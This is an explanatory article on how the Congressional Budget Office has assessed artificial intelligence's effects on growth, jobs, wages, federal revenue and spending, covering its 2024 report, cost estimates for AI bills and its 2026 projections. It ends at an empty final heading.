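# The Congressional Budget Office on the economic and budgetary effects of artificial intelligence

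## The December 2024 report: what CBO drew from research on growth, jobs and wages

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress budget projections, economic forecasts and estimates of what proposed laws would cost. Congress created the agency through the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to give lawmakers an alternative to figures from the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. CBO serves every congressional committee but gives priority to the House and Senate Budget Committees. It hires staff without regard to party and makes no policy recommendations, so members who disagree about policy can still use the same numbers. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026), the agency produces about a thousand cost estimates and dozens of reports a year.

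The baseline is CBO's ten-year projection of the budget and the economy if current laws generally stay unchanged. A cost estimate is CBO's estimate of how a particular bill would change federal spending and revenue compared with that baseline, and the law requires one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Artificial intelligence can change the baseline without new legislation, because the baseline depends on an economic forecast, and faster or slower growth in that forecast changes expected tax revenue.

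Much of that growth comes from labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, divide labor productivity growth into improvements in the quality of labor, more capital for each worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP). TFP measures how much output the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. If output per hour grows by 2 percent in a year, and better-trained workers account for 0.3 percentage points and additional equipment for 0.7, the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Spending on AI can appear in more than one of these parts, since servers and software count as capital, while better ways of organizing work around them count as TFP.

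### A report on channels, without a total

CBO published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (Congressional Budget Office, 2024), on 20 December 2024. The House Budget Committee, which commissioned the report, described it that day as a qualitative analysis (House Budget Committee, 2024). Earlier that year, the committee had held a roundtable on AI with Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Jason Payne, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Federal.

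According to CBO, AI may change how businesses and the federal government provide goods and services. Those changes could affect economic growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, and through them the federal budget. In its overview of these channels, CBO called the direction, size and timing of the budgetary effects uncertain. It would not commit itself even on whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending.

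CBO offered no overall forecast of AI's effects in its December 2024 report. In a baseline or cost estimate, by contrast, it typically aims for a figure in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which is possible only if its analysts can estimate that range.

The House Budget Committee took a more hopeful view. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page brief for its roundtable, it had already named economic growth and a lower deficit as possible benefits of AI, and it presented CBO's report as a step toward both. In January 2025 the House Budget Committee (2025) quoted the report again, alongside President Trump's order setting up the Department of Government Efficiency, which had a mandate to modernize federal technology. CBO's wording gives such uses limited support, because the quoted passages describe what AI "could" do and the report does not estimate how likely those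 effects are.

### From adoption to output

CBO wrote that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification did. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, which spread into most industries, keep improving, and make further inventions possible. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) places AI in this class but warns that its full benefits will take time and need further investment in skills, organization and business models.

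Output can rise in two ways. A business can make the same products with fewer hours of work or less equipment, which lowers its costs and frees resources to produce something else. Businesses can also develop new or better products, and sometimes entirely new industries emerge.

Most experiments with AI at work measure only the first route, because a researcher can time someone finishing a known task but cannot count sales of a product that nobody has designed yet. A later survey of 734 corporate executives gives some reason to think that these experiments miss a good part of the effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that gains in labor productivity came mainly through innovation and demand. The finding rests on the executives' own assessments, which are weaker evidence than measured output.

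Either route adds to national output only to the extent that businesses adopt the technology. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, cite CBO's report to support the point that adoption will take time. Many firms and agencies will need years to test tools, update systems, train workers and learn where the technology helps, so the gains will probably build gradually. Taxable profits can even dip at first, while businesses deduct the cost of their investment.

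Werner (2024), in *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds*, says the report put AI adoption by 2024 at 5 percent of US businesses. That is at the bottom of the range in a comparison of 16 surveys cited in a Federal Reserve note (2026), where the share of firms or workers using AI for work in mid-2024 ran from about 5 to 40 percent. Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can differ because a large company counts as one firm but has thousands of employees.

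The 5 percent figure is out of date. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17 and 20 percent for December 2025 to May 2026. Some of the rise comes from a change in the wording of the Census Bureau's question. Ramp points out in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the new version also covers uses not directly tied to production, such as back-office work. Ramp sells payment software to businesses and publishes a rival adoption index, but its objection to comparing the old series with the new one is still valid.

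### Tasks replaced, tasks helped and new work

Economists usually start an analysis of employment with tasks, because most jobs combine many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* explains to members of Congress that a new technology can substitute for a worker in some tasks and make the same worker more productive in others. For instance, a translator whose software drafts the routine passages spends more of the day on the difficult ones. If workers get more done in an hour, an employer needs fewer of them for the same amount of work, but each hour of work also brings in more revenue, which can raise wages.

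Gaudette and Moller, citing CBO's report, write that AI might shift income from labor to capital by raising returns to business owners and investors while lowering wages or employment. They write that it might also raise wages by making workers more productive, creating new tasks or supporting new industries.

Which of these happens depends largely on demand. In a customer service study that the next part describes in full, agents without an AI assistant handled 2.6 chats an hour, and agents with one handled 2.97. At those rates, about 875 agents with the assistant can handle the 2,600 chats an hour that 1,000 agents handle without it. If the number of chats stays the same, the center needs about 125 fewer agents. If better or cheaper service brings in 14 percent more chats, all 1,000 keep their jobs. The assistant has the same effect on each agent in both cases, so an analyst can't tell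 which will happen by measuring the agents' speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide survey of research on AI, likewise states that employment or wages can rise if demand for the output grows at least as much as productivity, and may fall if it does not.

New work is the hardest of these effects to study. Past technologies created occupations that nobody had foreseen, and cheaper production in one part of the economy can raise demand for labor in parts that are not automated. Experiments on existing tasks cannot measure either effect. CBO could point to good historical grounds for thinking that AI might create work in these ways, but it could not count the future jobs.

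### The evidence from workplaces

Werner mentions customer service as one of the report's examples of generative AI raising efficiency. The best-known research on that setting is "Generative AI at Work", which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond released in 2023. They studied a Fortune 500 company's customer-support center, where an AI assistant suggested responses to agents during chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

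According to a summary by the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-based foundation, agents with the assistant resolved about 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour. The least experienced and lowest-skilled agents gained over 30 percent, and fewer agents left their jobs. The figures of 2.6 and 2.97 chats an hour come from a chart of the same research, based on a sample of 5,179 agents, that the investment firm BOND reproduces in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

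This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the agents were doing their ordinary jobs, there were thousands of them, and the outcome was a count of finished work. It is a much weaker guide to other occupations, because few suit a language model as well. Support chats are short, take place entirely in text and have a clear end, and many centers have large records of earlier chats that contain good answers. The tool also only suggested replies to a person, so its effects on staffing could differ greatly from those of a system that handles the whole chat.

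A second experiment, on writing, had a similar result. Researchers gave college-educated professionals writing projects to do with and without ChatGPT, according to eTrade for all, a partnership of development organizations. Participants became quicker with ChatGPT, and the less skilled also produced better work. Nurski and Ruer (2024) reviewed the research available by March 2024 in *Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence in the European Labour Market* and found that less experienced or less skilled workers consistently gained the most within an occupation. CBO therefore had fairly uniform findings to draw on by the end of that year.

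Wiles and Horton (2024) also gave a reason for caution about the numbers. In their October paper, they accepted the customer-service result and cited another success, in which patients in England left hospital sooner when their surgeons worked with robots. In most cases, though, they found that AI improved the quality of work less in real settings than in the laboratory. Ordinary work, unlike self-contained laboratory tasks, depends on context that the tool may lack.

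Later reviews also find that AI speeds up work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives typical gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments, with outliers at both ends. The customer-service study that became the standard example found an average gain of 14 to 15 percent, at the low end of the workplace range, so it did not exaggerate what researchers would find elsewhere.

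The gap between these experiments and what whole companies report remains unexplained. ITPro, a technology news site, reported on a survey in which about nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on employment over three years, and nearly as many had seen none on productivity. A likely reason is that companies use AI only lightly. Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms had adopted AI in some form, but that this adoption consisted mostly of subscriptions. A worker who occasionally uses a chat assistant may save an hour a week without noticeably changing the company's results.

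### Why CBO separated generative AI from earlier AI

In a passage that the House Budget Committee quoted, CBO cited evidence that generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, to some extent makes the less skilled workers in an occupation more productive instead of replacing them. CBO contrasted this with research on earlier forms of AI, which had found that the technology raised the wages of some skilled workers.

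CBO's phrase "within a given occupation" limits the claim a good deal. The low-skilled workers in the customer-service study were new or weak agents, whom the researchers compared with stronger agents in the same center. The assistant narrowed the gap between these two groups. The experiment provides no evidence on whether it narrows the gap between call-center agents and lawyers.

One plausible explanation for the contrast is that the systems produce different kinds of output. A generative assistant gives a novice the sort of answer an experienced colleague would give, so experienced workers learn little from it. Much of the earlier AI classified data or made predictions, and its output was most useful to people who already knew how to build such systems or act on their results.

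The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor have written much of the research behind both halves of this argument, and the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *CBO Report* (2024) records that CBO cited work by both. Steele (2024) compares their positions. Autor thinks that AI may reduce earnings inequality by helping weaker performers in white-collar and creative work, as it did in the call center. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2022 that firms with more exposure to AI hired more people with AI skills and cut back on other hiring. Because that result concerns hiring, it supports CBO's remark about skilled workers' wages only indirectly, though it is consistent with AI having raised demand for a small group of specialists.

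The contrast has partly held up since. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Rinehart cited studies in several fields to call AI a skill equalizer, but added that highly skilled workers often benefited less and that some did worse with the tools than without them. If that pattern is general, AI narrows the gap between workers partly because the most skilled improve little or not at all.

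The outlook across occupations is less even. Kinder, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, estimated that generative AI could disrupt at least half the tasks of more than 30 percent of workers, especially in middle- and higher-paid professions. Earlier automation mostly affected routine and blue-collar work, so on that estimate the pressure would fall on workers whom earlier technology had favored. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues instead expected changes that would favor better-paid workers, with larger companies reducing routine clerical jobs more and smaller ones adding more technical jobs. AI could thus narrow pay gaps within occupations while widening them between occupations. CBO's sentence is compatible with that outcome, so it is not a forecast of falling inequality.

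### What a review of research can establish

A review like CBO's is good for establishing the direction of AI's effect on a specific group of workers doing a specific task. For example, several independent teams found that generative AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones at the same job, and a plausible mechanism explains why. Estimating a national total from these findings requires quantities that workplace experiments do not measure.

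The task framework that Acemoglu published in 2024 makes the missing quantities visible. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, builds on that framework and adds a timetable for adoption modeled on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing. In a simplified form, the calculation is

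gain in TFP ≈ s × a × c

where s is the share of all production costs that goes to labor in the tasks AI can help with, a is the proportion of that work in which people actually use AI, and c is the saving in labor where they do use it.

The customer-service study provides a value for c. An agent who resolves 14 percent more issues per hour needs about 12 percent less time for each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the affected tasks make up a fifth of all costs and that each yields the same saving. Full adoption would then raise the economy's output from given labor and capital by about 2.5 percent. Surveys put adoption in mid-2024 at between 5 and 40 percent, which would make the gain between just over 0.1 percent and 1 percent. The disagreement among surveys about adoption therefore changes the answer eightfold, and the value of s and the similarity of other jobs to customer support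 are also open to dispute.

The timing of a gain matters as much to a budget office as its size. A 2.5 percent gain spread evenly over ten years adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth throughout the baseline. If the same gain is spread over thirty years, only a third of it falls within the ten-year baseline. The formula also leaves out new products, which may account for the larger part of the total gain, according to the executives.

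CBO did not attempt this multiplication in 2024. It first gave a figure for generative AI in its February 2026 projections, which include a small addition to productivity growth. Other experts on the federal budget have kept to ranges. The Congressional Research Service's *The Macroeconomic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) left open whether AI would prove as transformative as some expect. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (July 2026), still judged the nature, timing and magnitude of the changes highly uncertain. Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, and his coauthors worked through long-term scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for capital, and asked what each would mean for federal debt.

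## Federal revenue and spending: the channels CBO described and the AI bills it has costed

According to Werner, CBO's December 2024 report described two ways AI can affect the federal budget: through its adoption across the economy and through its use within government agencies. When companies adopt AI, they change how much tax people owe and how many people qualify for benefits. An agency that adopts AI may collect more tax or make fewer mistaken payments, but it also has to pay for the system.

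### Taxes and benefits as the economy changes

Higher productivity raises profits and wages, and the government taxes both. On its own, the extra revenue lowers the deficit, which is the amount by which a year's spending exceeds its revenue. The size of the reduction depends on who receives the extra income. Fortune (2026) reported in July that individual income taxes had made up 52 percent of federal revenue so far that fiscal year and corporate taxes about 6 percent. The United States generally taxes wages more heavily than capital gains or corporate profits, and investors pay no tax on a gain until they sell.

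A simple example with invented tax rates shows how much the split between wages and capital income matters. Suppose people earn $100 in total, $60 of it in wages taxed at 25 percent and $40 from capital taxed at 15 percent, so the government collects $21. AI then raises total income by 5 percent, to $105. If wages and capital income grow at the same rate, revenue also rises by 5 percent. If wages instead fall to $52.50 and capital income rises to the same amount, the government still collects $21. Revenue would fall only if wages dropped by more than an eighth, which would be a drastic shift, but a smaller shift from wages to capital would still reduce the gain.

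Investment in AI can also reduce federal revenue at first and raise it later. A company that buys $10 million of servers and deducts the full cost at once pays $2.1 million less tax that year, at the 21 percent corporate rate. If the servers earn more than they cost, the government taxes the profit in later years. But a company that keeps building data centers keeps claiming new deductions, so a boom that lasted most of a decade could hold down corporate tax revenue for most of a ten-year projection.

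Workers who lose their jobs add to the deficit because they pay less tax and some of them claim unemployment benefits, Medicaid or food assistance. Long-term growth may offset some of this cost, according to Werner's summary, but the cost depends heavily on how long people stay out of work.

A past program gives some idea of what retraining could cost. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, received $633.6 million in fiscal year 2021 and served 107,454 workers, according to The Center Square, a news service. That is about $5,900 per worker, so similar help for a million people would cost roughly $5.9 billion. The program's authorization lapsed in 2022, and a projection that assumes current law would not include such help for workers displaced by AI.

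Congress could create a new program. Former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf told The Center Square in July 2026 that faster growth from AI can improve the budget if lawmakers do nothing about the disruption, but he neither expected nor recommended that they do nothing.

### Federal agencies' own use of AI

Tax enforcement is the clearest case in which AI would lower the deficit. In a passage that the House Budget Committee quoted, CBO wrote that revenue could rise if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could use AI to strengthen its audits and taxpayers' compliance. The IRS audits only a small share of tax returns, so software that picked out the returns most likely to understate income would bring in more money from the same number of audits.

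The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal programs for Congress. However, 77 of the 126 were still in development. GAO also noted the agency's major staffing reductions in 2025. Better selection of returns brings in little money if the IRS lacks the auditors to examine them, so the list is weak evidence of extra revenue.

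AI could raise or lower spending on benefit programs. CBO wrote that using AI successfully against fraud could reduce improper payments in Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security, the largest programs whose spending does not depend on annual appropriations. Werner notes that criminals can use the same technology to produce more convincing false claims. Improving service could also raise spending. CBO thought that programs might spend more to take advantage of the technology, and if AI made a benefits application easier to complete, more eligible people would probably apply, increasing the program's cost.

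Buying AI systems raises spending, but CBO pointed out that they could replace other things agencies use. In its example, AI could replace software that an agency would otherwise have kept using for statistical analysis. The Defense Department, which is exploring AI for logistics and weapons, likewise has to weigh the initial investment against possible later savings.

Time saved by an agency's staff reduces the deficit only if the agency returns the unspent money or Congress appropriates less. Congress sets most agencies' operating budgets each year, and an agency whose analysts finish sooner may give them more work.

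Several of these effects have early costs and late benefits, so the net effect could raise the deficit in the first years of a projection and lower it in the last.

### What a cost estimate counts

A bill gives CBO's analysts something more definite to work with, because it lists duties and sometimes an amount of money. The analysts distinguish direct spending, which follows from the law itself, as Social Security benefits do, from spending subject to appropriation, which happens only if Congress provides the money in a later bill. Most AI bills that CBO has costed involve spending subject to appropriation, so passing one of them would not by itself add its estimated cost to the deficit.

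CBO's estimate for H.R. 9466, a 2024 bill, is the simplest example of its method. The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary guidelines for AI systems and report to Congress on the results. CBO (2024) expected NIST to need one more person, at an average cost of $270,000 in 2025. Over five years, that comes to $1.35 million, or slightly more with inflation. CBO's published estimate is $1 million.

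CBO made a similar but somewhat larger estimate for the AI LEAD Act. The bill would set up a council of chief AI officers from 24 federal agencies, have each agency write an AI strategy, and have GAO study how well the arrangement worked. *S. 2293, AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023) puts the total cost at $11 million over 2023–2028. Based on other government-wide councils, CBO concluded that this one would need five full-time employees. Staff, travel and information technology account for $10 million, and the strategies and reports for the remaining $1 million.

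Bills that authorize grants cost far more. H.R. 5351 would authorize about $1.1 billion a year from 2027 through 2031 for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support AI education through scholarships, fellowships, research awards, groups of schoolteachers and a publicity campaign. CBO assumed that Congress would pass the bill near the start of fiscal year 2027 and provide the full amount every year. The authorizations total $5.3 billion, but CBO estimated that the bill would cost $2.8 billion through 2031 and another $2.1 billion after that.

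The difference arises because an agency has to invite applications, choose among them and then pay out each award over several years. Based on the record of similar programs, CBO expected NSF to spend $42 million in 2027, about 4 percent of that year's authorization, and $907 million in 2031.

Some AI bills cost almost nothing. CBO's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) shows no effect on direct spending or revenue, and less than $500,000 in spending subject to appropriation. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security assess the threat from terrorists' use of generative AI, which the department can do cheaply with its existing analysts.

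For many other bills, CBO gives no figure for the spending that matters most. The Future of AI Innovation Act would direct several agencies to research and test AI systems and award prizes, and would let the Department of Commerce spend between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year for three years on a new foundation for standards. CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), a table of bills from the Senate Commerce Committee, lists the bill's direct spending and revenue effects as zero and its spending subject to appropriation as "not estimated".

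The same words appear beside the other AI bills in that table and beside all five in its counterpart for the House Science Committee, CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024). A bill marked this way can still cost money. The NSF AI Education Act of 2024, which also offered scholarships, fellowships and research awards, was "not estimated" in both tables. CBO estimated that H.R. 5351, which had a similar purpose but specified an amount of money, would cost $2.8 billion in its first five years.

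The PREPARED for AI Act would require agencies to assess the risks of AI systems and include privacy and security protections in their contracts. It would also authorize two pilot programs for acquiring new technology, with limits of $25 million and $10 million. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment* (2024) includes an analysis in which CBO assumed that agencies would need two years to update their rules before signing any pilot contracts. Such a delay pushes much of the spending toward the end of a five-year estimate or beyond it.

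CBO reports costs to private companies separately from a bill's effects on the federal budget. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, it reports whether a bill would impose duties on businesses or on state and local governments, and whether the cost would exceed a set threshold. One bill in the Senate Commerce table, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, would require companies with certain high-impact AI systems to certify that they met federal testing standards. CBO expected less than $500,000 in revenue from penalties. It could not determine whether compliance would cost companies more than the $200 million threshold, because the standards did not exist yet. Compliance costs could therefore be the bill's largest economic effect, though its budget figures do not include them.

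### Growth outside the estimate

CBO's conventional estimates leave out budgetary feedback, the change in revenue and spending that follows when a policy changes the size of the economy. They also leave out changes in the government's net interest payments, as CBO (2026) explains in a working paper on its methods. For H.R. 5351, CBO therefore counts the scholarships but not the extra tax that better-trained graduates might later pay. The CREATE AI Act would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and a House committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). A conventional estimate of that bill would include the cost of running the resource but not the budgetary effects of any growth that came from the research.

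The omission could matter even for a modest program. US output is around $30 trillion a year, and federal revenue is around 17 percent of that. If an AI education program raised output by 0.01 percent, the government would collect about $500 million more each year. That would cover the first five years' cost of H.R. 5351 in less than six years. But nobody could find an increase that small in the national accounts or trace it to one program.

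CBO does estimate feedback for some major laws, including the 2025 reconciliation act, a large package of tax and spending changes. Analysts first worked out how each provision would affect the economy, for example by changing how much people work or companies invest. They turned those effects into inputs for CBO's economic models, which produced changes in output, employment, wages, profits and interest rates. From these they calculated the changes in revenue and spending. More than 80 CBO staff members contributed, and CBO published the results in February 2026, seven months after the conventional estimate. CBO's estimate for the NIST guidelines bill, by contrast, lists one staff contact and a reviewer.

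Economic feedback can also worsen a bill's estimated effects. CBO estimates that a lasting rise of 1 percentage point in the debt-to-GDP ratio eventually raises the interest rate on 10-year Treasury notes by almost 0.02 percentage points and reduces private investment by almost 0.1 percent a year. If Congress borrowed to pay for an AI program, a full analysis would have to subtract the effect of the lost investment from any growth the program produced.

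Better evidence would be more useful here than a bigger model. CBO says its estimates are particularly uncertain when it has little direct research on a policy, and gives the economic effects of changes to spectrum auctions as an example. The effect of AI scholarships on national productivity is at least as hard to estimate. In July 2025, CBO sent two members of Congress its early findings on what federal spending on nondefense research and development does for economic output and the budget. But even a reliable average for all such research would be of little help in estimating the effects of a particular AI grant program. If CBO credited AI bills with growth on weak evidence, the sponsors of every other education or research bill could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

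### How Congress has used the report

The House Budget Committee has used CBO's report mainly to argue for more efficient government. Its *President Trump Launches Government Modernization Effort Through DOGE* (2025), published on 22 January, said that AI was expected to raise government productivity and reduce spending, but acknowledged that much research remained on how best to apply it. Nine days later, the House Budget Committee (2025) cited the report again in a release about ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's product for government agencies, and described its own role as assessing technology that could reduce the deficit.

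In these releases, the committee used the report to argue for AI and for the Department of Government Efficiency. The releases are not evidence that the report influenced the department's creation, because President Trump signed the order before the committee published its January 22 release.

Elmendorf told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on federal taxes and spending, even as lawmakers debated safety and national security. He called Congress "definitely behind" on the fiscal side. This is one expert's impression, and he had just published a paper on the subject with Dynan and Sheiner, but it is consistent with the bills above. They pay for research, education, standards and oversight, and none of them changes taxes or unemployment benefits in case AI displaces workers.

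Elmendorf said his first priority would be worker training and job placement, and he suggested reviving Trade Adjustment Assistance to cover people who lose their jobs for any reason. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan bill that would make companies report layoffs related to AI, had been stuck in a Senate committee since November 2025. Elmendorf generally favors collecting more data, but he doubts that anyone can reliably separate jobs lost to AI from those lost for other reasons.

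## The 2026 projections: how CBO put a number on AI

To project ten years of tax revenue, CBO needs a single projection of national output. Leaving AI out would mean assuming that it adds nothing extra to output. In February 2026, CBO estimated that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

### The growth model

CBO economist Aaron Betz explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, slides for a July 2025 seminar, that the agency projects potential output with a growth model of the type Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s. A separate model projects actual output, which drops below potential in a recession and can exceed it in a boom.

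The growth model has three main inputs: the potential labor force, the services that the capital stock provides, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector. Capital services are what equipment, buildings and software contribute to production in a year. A million dollars of servers provides more services each year than a million dollars of warehouses, because servers wear out in a few years while warehouses last for decades. CBO defines potential TFP as TFP without the ups and downs of the business cycle.

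Models of this type usually combine the inputs as follows:

growth of output ≈ (1 − α) × growth of labor + α × growth of capital services + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. A common textbook value is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for labor. Suppose labor grows by 0.4 percent a year, capital services by 2.4 percent and TFP by 0.8 percent. Labor then contributes 0.28 percentage points of growth, capital 0.72 and TFP 0.8, for a total of 1.8 percent.

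AI can enter this formula as capital and as TFP, and it would also affect the labor term if it led people to leave the labor force. CBO often reports a combined measure, potential labor force productivity, which is potential output divided by the potential labor force.

### AI in the 2025 baseline

CBO completed the economic forecast for its January 2025 baseline on 4 December 2024, sixteen days before it published its qualitative report on AI. The overview of CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) projected average economic growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2035. It attributed about four-fifths of that growth to a more productive labor force and the rest to a larger one, and it did not mention AI.

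Betz's slides explain how a forecast can account for new technologies without naming them. CBO based its projection of long-run TFP growth on a weighted average of the previous 25 years, a period in which businesses adopted broadband, smartphones and cloud computing. Using that average implies that future inventions will raise productivity about as fast as those did. CBO then adjusts the result for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of the past 25 years.

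The slides give several examples of these adjustments. CBO estimated that an additional dollar of public infrastructure raises potential output by 12.4 cents, and counted the gain as higher productivity. A surge in immigration lowered TFP at first, because the new workers were younger and less educated on average, but it brought in scientists and engineers whose effect on innovation would grow over ten years. Betz also covered research tax incentives, oil leasing, spectrum auctions and student loans. AI was not among the examples, so any effect it had on the 2025 baseline probably came through the historical average.

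### Was February 2026 the first time?

CBO put a specific AI productivity assumption into its official baseline for the first time in February 2026, according to *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (July 2026). The article, from the Chinese business site Huxiu, is a digest of an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

That is probably right for the ten-year baseline, but CBO had mentioned the effect a month earlier. In a January report on the economy through 2028, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, but gave no number. Both publications use the forecast CBO completed on 3 December 2025.

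CBO may have already allowed for some AI effect in its previous short-term forecast, in September 2025. When the January report explains what had changed since then, it cites the government shutdown, tariffs and immigration, but not AI. Alternatively, CBO may have considered the effect through 2028 too small to list. At 0.1 points a year, AI would add only about 0.3 percent to output by the end of 2028.

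### The February 2026 figures

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) puts AI's boost to productivity at 0.1 percentage points over the period 2026 to 2036. Lawder and Cowan (2026), reporting for Reuters, describe the same amount as about 10 basis points of additional output a year. By 2036, output is 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI, according to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*.

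Even with this addition, CBO expects modest growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real growth, which excludes inflation, will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, the same rate CBO projected a year earlier for 2027 to 2035. It projects that potential output will grow 2.1 percent a year through 2030 and 1.8 percent a year after that, because potential labor force productivity will grow more slowly in the later years. CBO expects businesses to be using generative AI more widely by then, but the resulting productivity gain is too small to prevent the slowdown.

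The boost is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. CBO sees about a two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year through 2036. That range spans 2.4 percentage points, 24 times the AI effect. If growth turns out half a point higher or lower than CBO projected, readers won't be able to tell from the growth figure alone whether CBO's estimate for AI was right.

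### Data centers and a smaller labor force

Spending on AI infrastructure affects the forecast separately from the productivity boost. Bove reports that CBO expected business investment to grow by 3.9 percent in 2026, largely because of data centers, advanced computers and the intellectual property needed to run AI. By then, large technology companies had committed about $650 billion to AI infrastructure for the year.

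This investment raises demand and output as soon as construction starts, since GDP includes the work of building a data center. Imported chips add much less, because GDP counts only domestic production. Once the center opens, its computers raise output by adding to capital services for as long as they last. Chips become outdated quickly, so companies have to keep spending heavily to maintain their computing capacity. In CBO's projections, growth in business investment slows through 2029 and then starts to pick up, but it stays faster than growth in potential output throughout.

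A smaller labor force counters AI's effect on output. CBO now expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year on average, half the rate it projected a year earlier, and Bove puts the reduction at 2.4 million working-age people by 2035. If all of them would have been in the US labor force, which is about 170 million people, their absence would make it about 1.4 percent smaller. With a weight of 0.7 on labor, output would be about 1 percent lower, which is as much as CBO expects AI to add.

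This is a rough calculation, because some working-age people do not look for work and businesses would adjust their investment. But it helps explain why CBO's projected growth rate hardly changed after the agency added AI. On the summary page for its February outlook, CBO (2026) describes faster productivity growth from generative AI and slow growth of the labor supply as offsetting factors.

### No visible allowance for displaced workers

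CBO projects that unemployment will reach 4.6 percent in 2026, fall to 4.4 percent by 2028 and return to 4.2 percent in 2032. That last figure is its estimate of the noncyclical rate, the unemployment that remains when the economy is neither weak nor overheated. A year earlier, CBO had expected a slightly higher rate, 4.3 percent, at the end of 2035, so if the new forecast included lasting job losses from AI, something else would have to more than offset them.

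People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so displacement could also show up as a drop in labor force participation. CBO projects that participation will fall from 62.5 percent of the adult population in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, but it attributes the decline to changes in the composition of the population, most importantly aging.

CBO does not project a shift of income from workers to owners either. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts wages and salaries at 42.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and at an average of 42.1 percent from 2031 to 2036. Domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3 percent to 10 percent. In 2024, CBO described displacement of workers and a shift toward capital income as possible effects of AI, but neither is visible in these totals.

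The totals are compatible with a lot of disruption. If AI eliminated a million jobs and the workers soon found others, unemployment would still return to 4.2 percent. But the projection would be too optimistic if many of them stayed out of work or had to accept much lower pay.

### What 1 percent of output is worth

The following calculation uses CBO's published totals but is not CBO's own. An extra 0.1 percent a year compounds to about 1 percent over ten years (1.001¹⁰ ≈ 1.01), which matches the reported gain. CBO projects revenue of $8,301 billion in 2036, equal to 17.8 percent of GDP, so GDP that year is about $46.6 trillion. One percent of that is $466 billion. If the government collects the same 17.8 percent of the additional output, it receives roughly $83 billion.

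The extra $83 billion in revenue is less than 3 percent of the $3,115 billion deficit that CBO projects for 2036. It is already included in the $8,301 billion of projected revenue, because CBO built the AI effect into the forecast behind that projection. Without AI, the projected deficit would be larger.

The tax rate on the additional income could differ from the average. Real wage growth moves some people into higher tax brackets, which would push revenue above $83 billion. Revenue would be below $83 billion if a larger share of the income went to profits and capital gains.

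If the gain builds evenly from 0.1 percent of output in 2027 to 1 percent in 2036, the extra revenue over those ten years totals about $410 billion. The total would be smaller if most of the gain came late in the decade.

Debt is lower relative to GDP partly because GDP is larger. CBO projects debt of $56.2 trillion in 2036, or 120 percent of GDP. If output were 1 percent lower and debt $300 billion higher, the ratio would be about 122 percent. About two-thirds of that difference comes from the smaller economy and the rest from the additional borrowing.

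### Why the budget keeps less than the revenue

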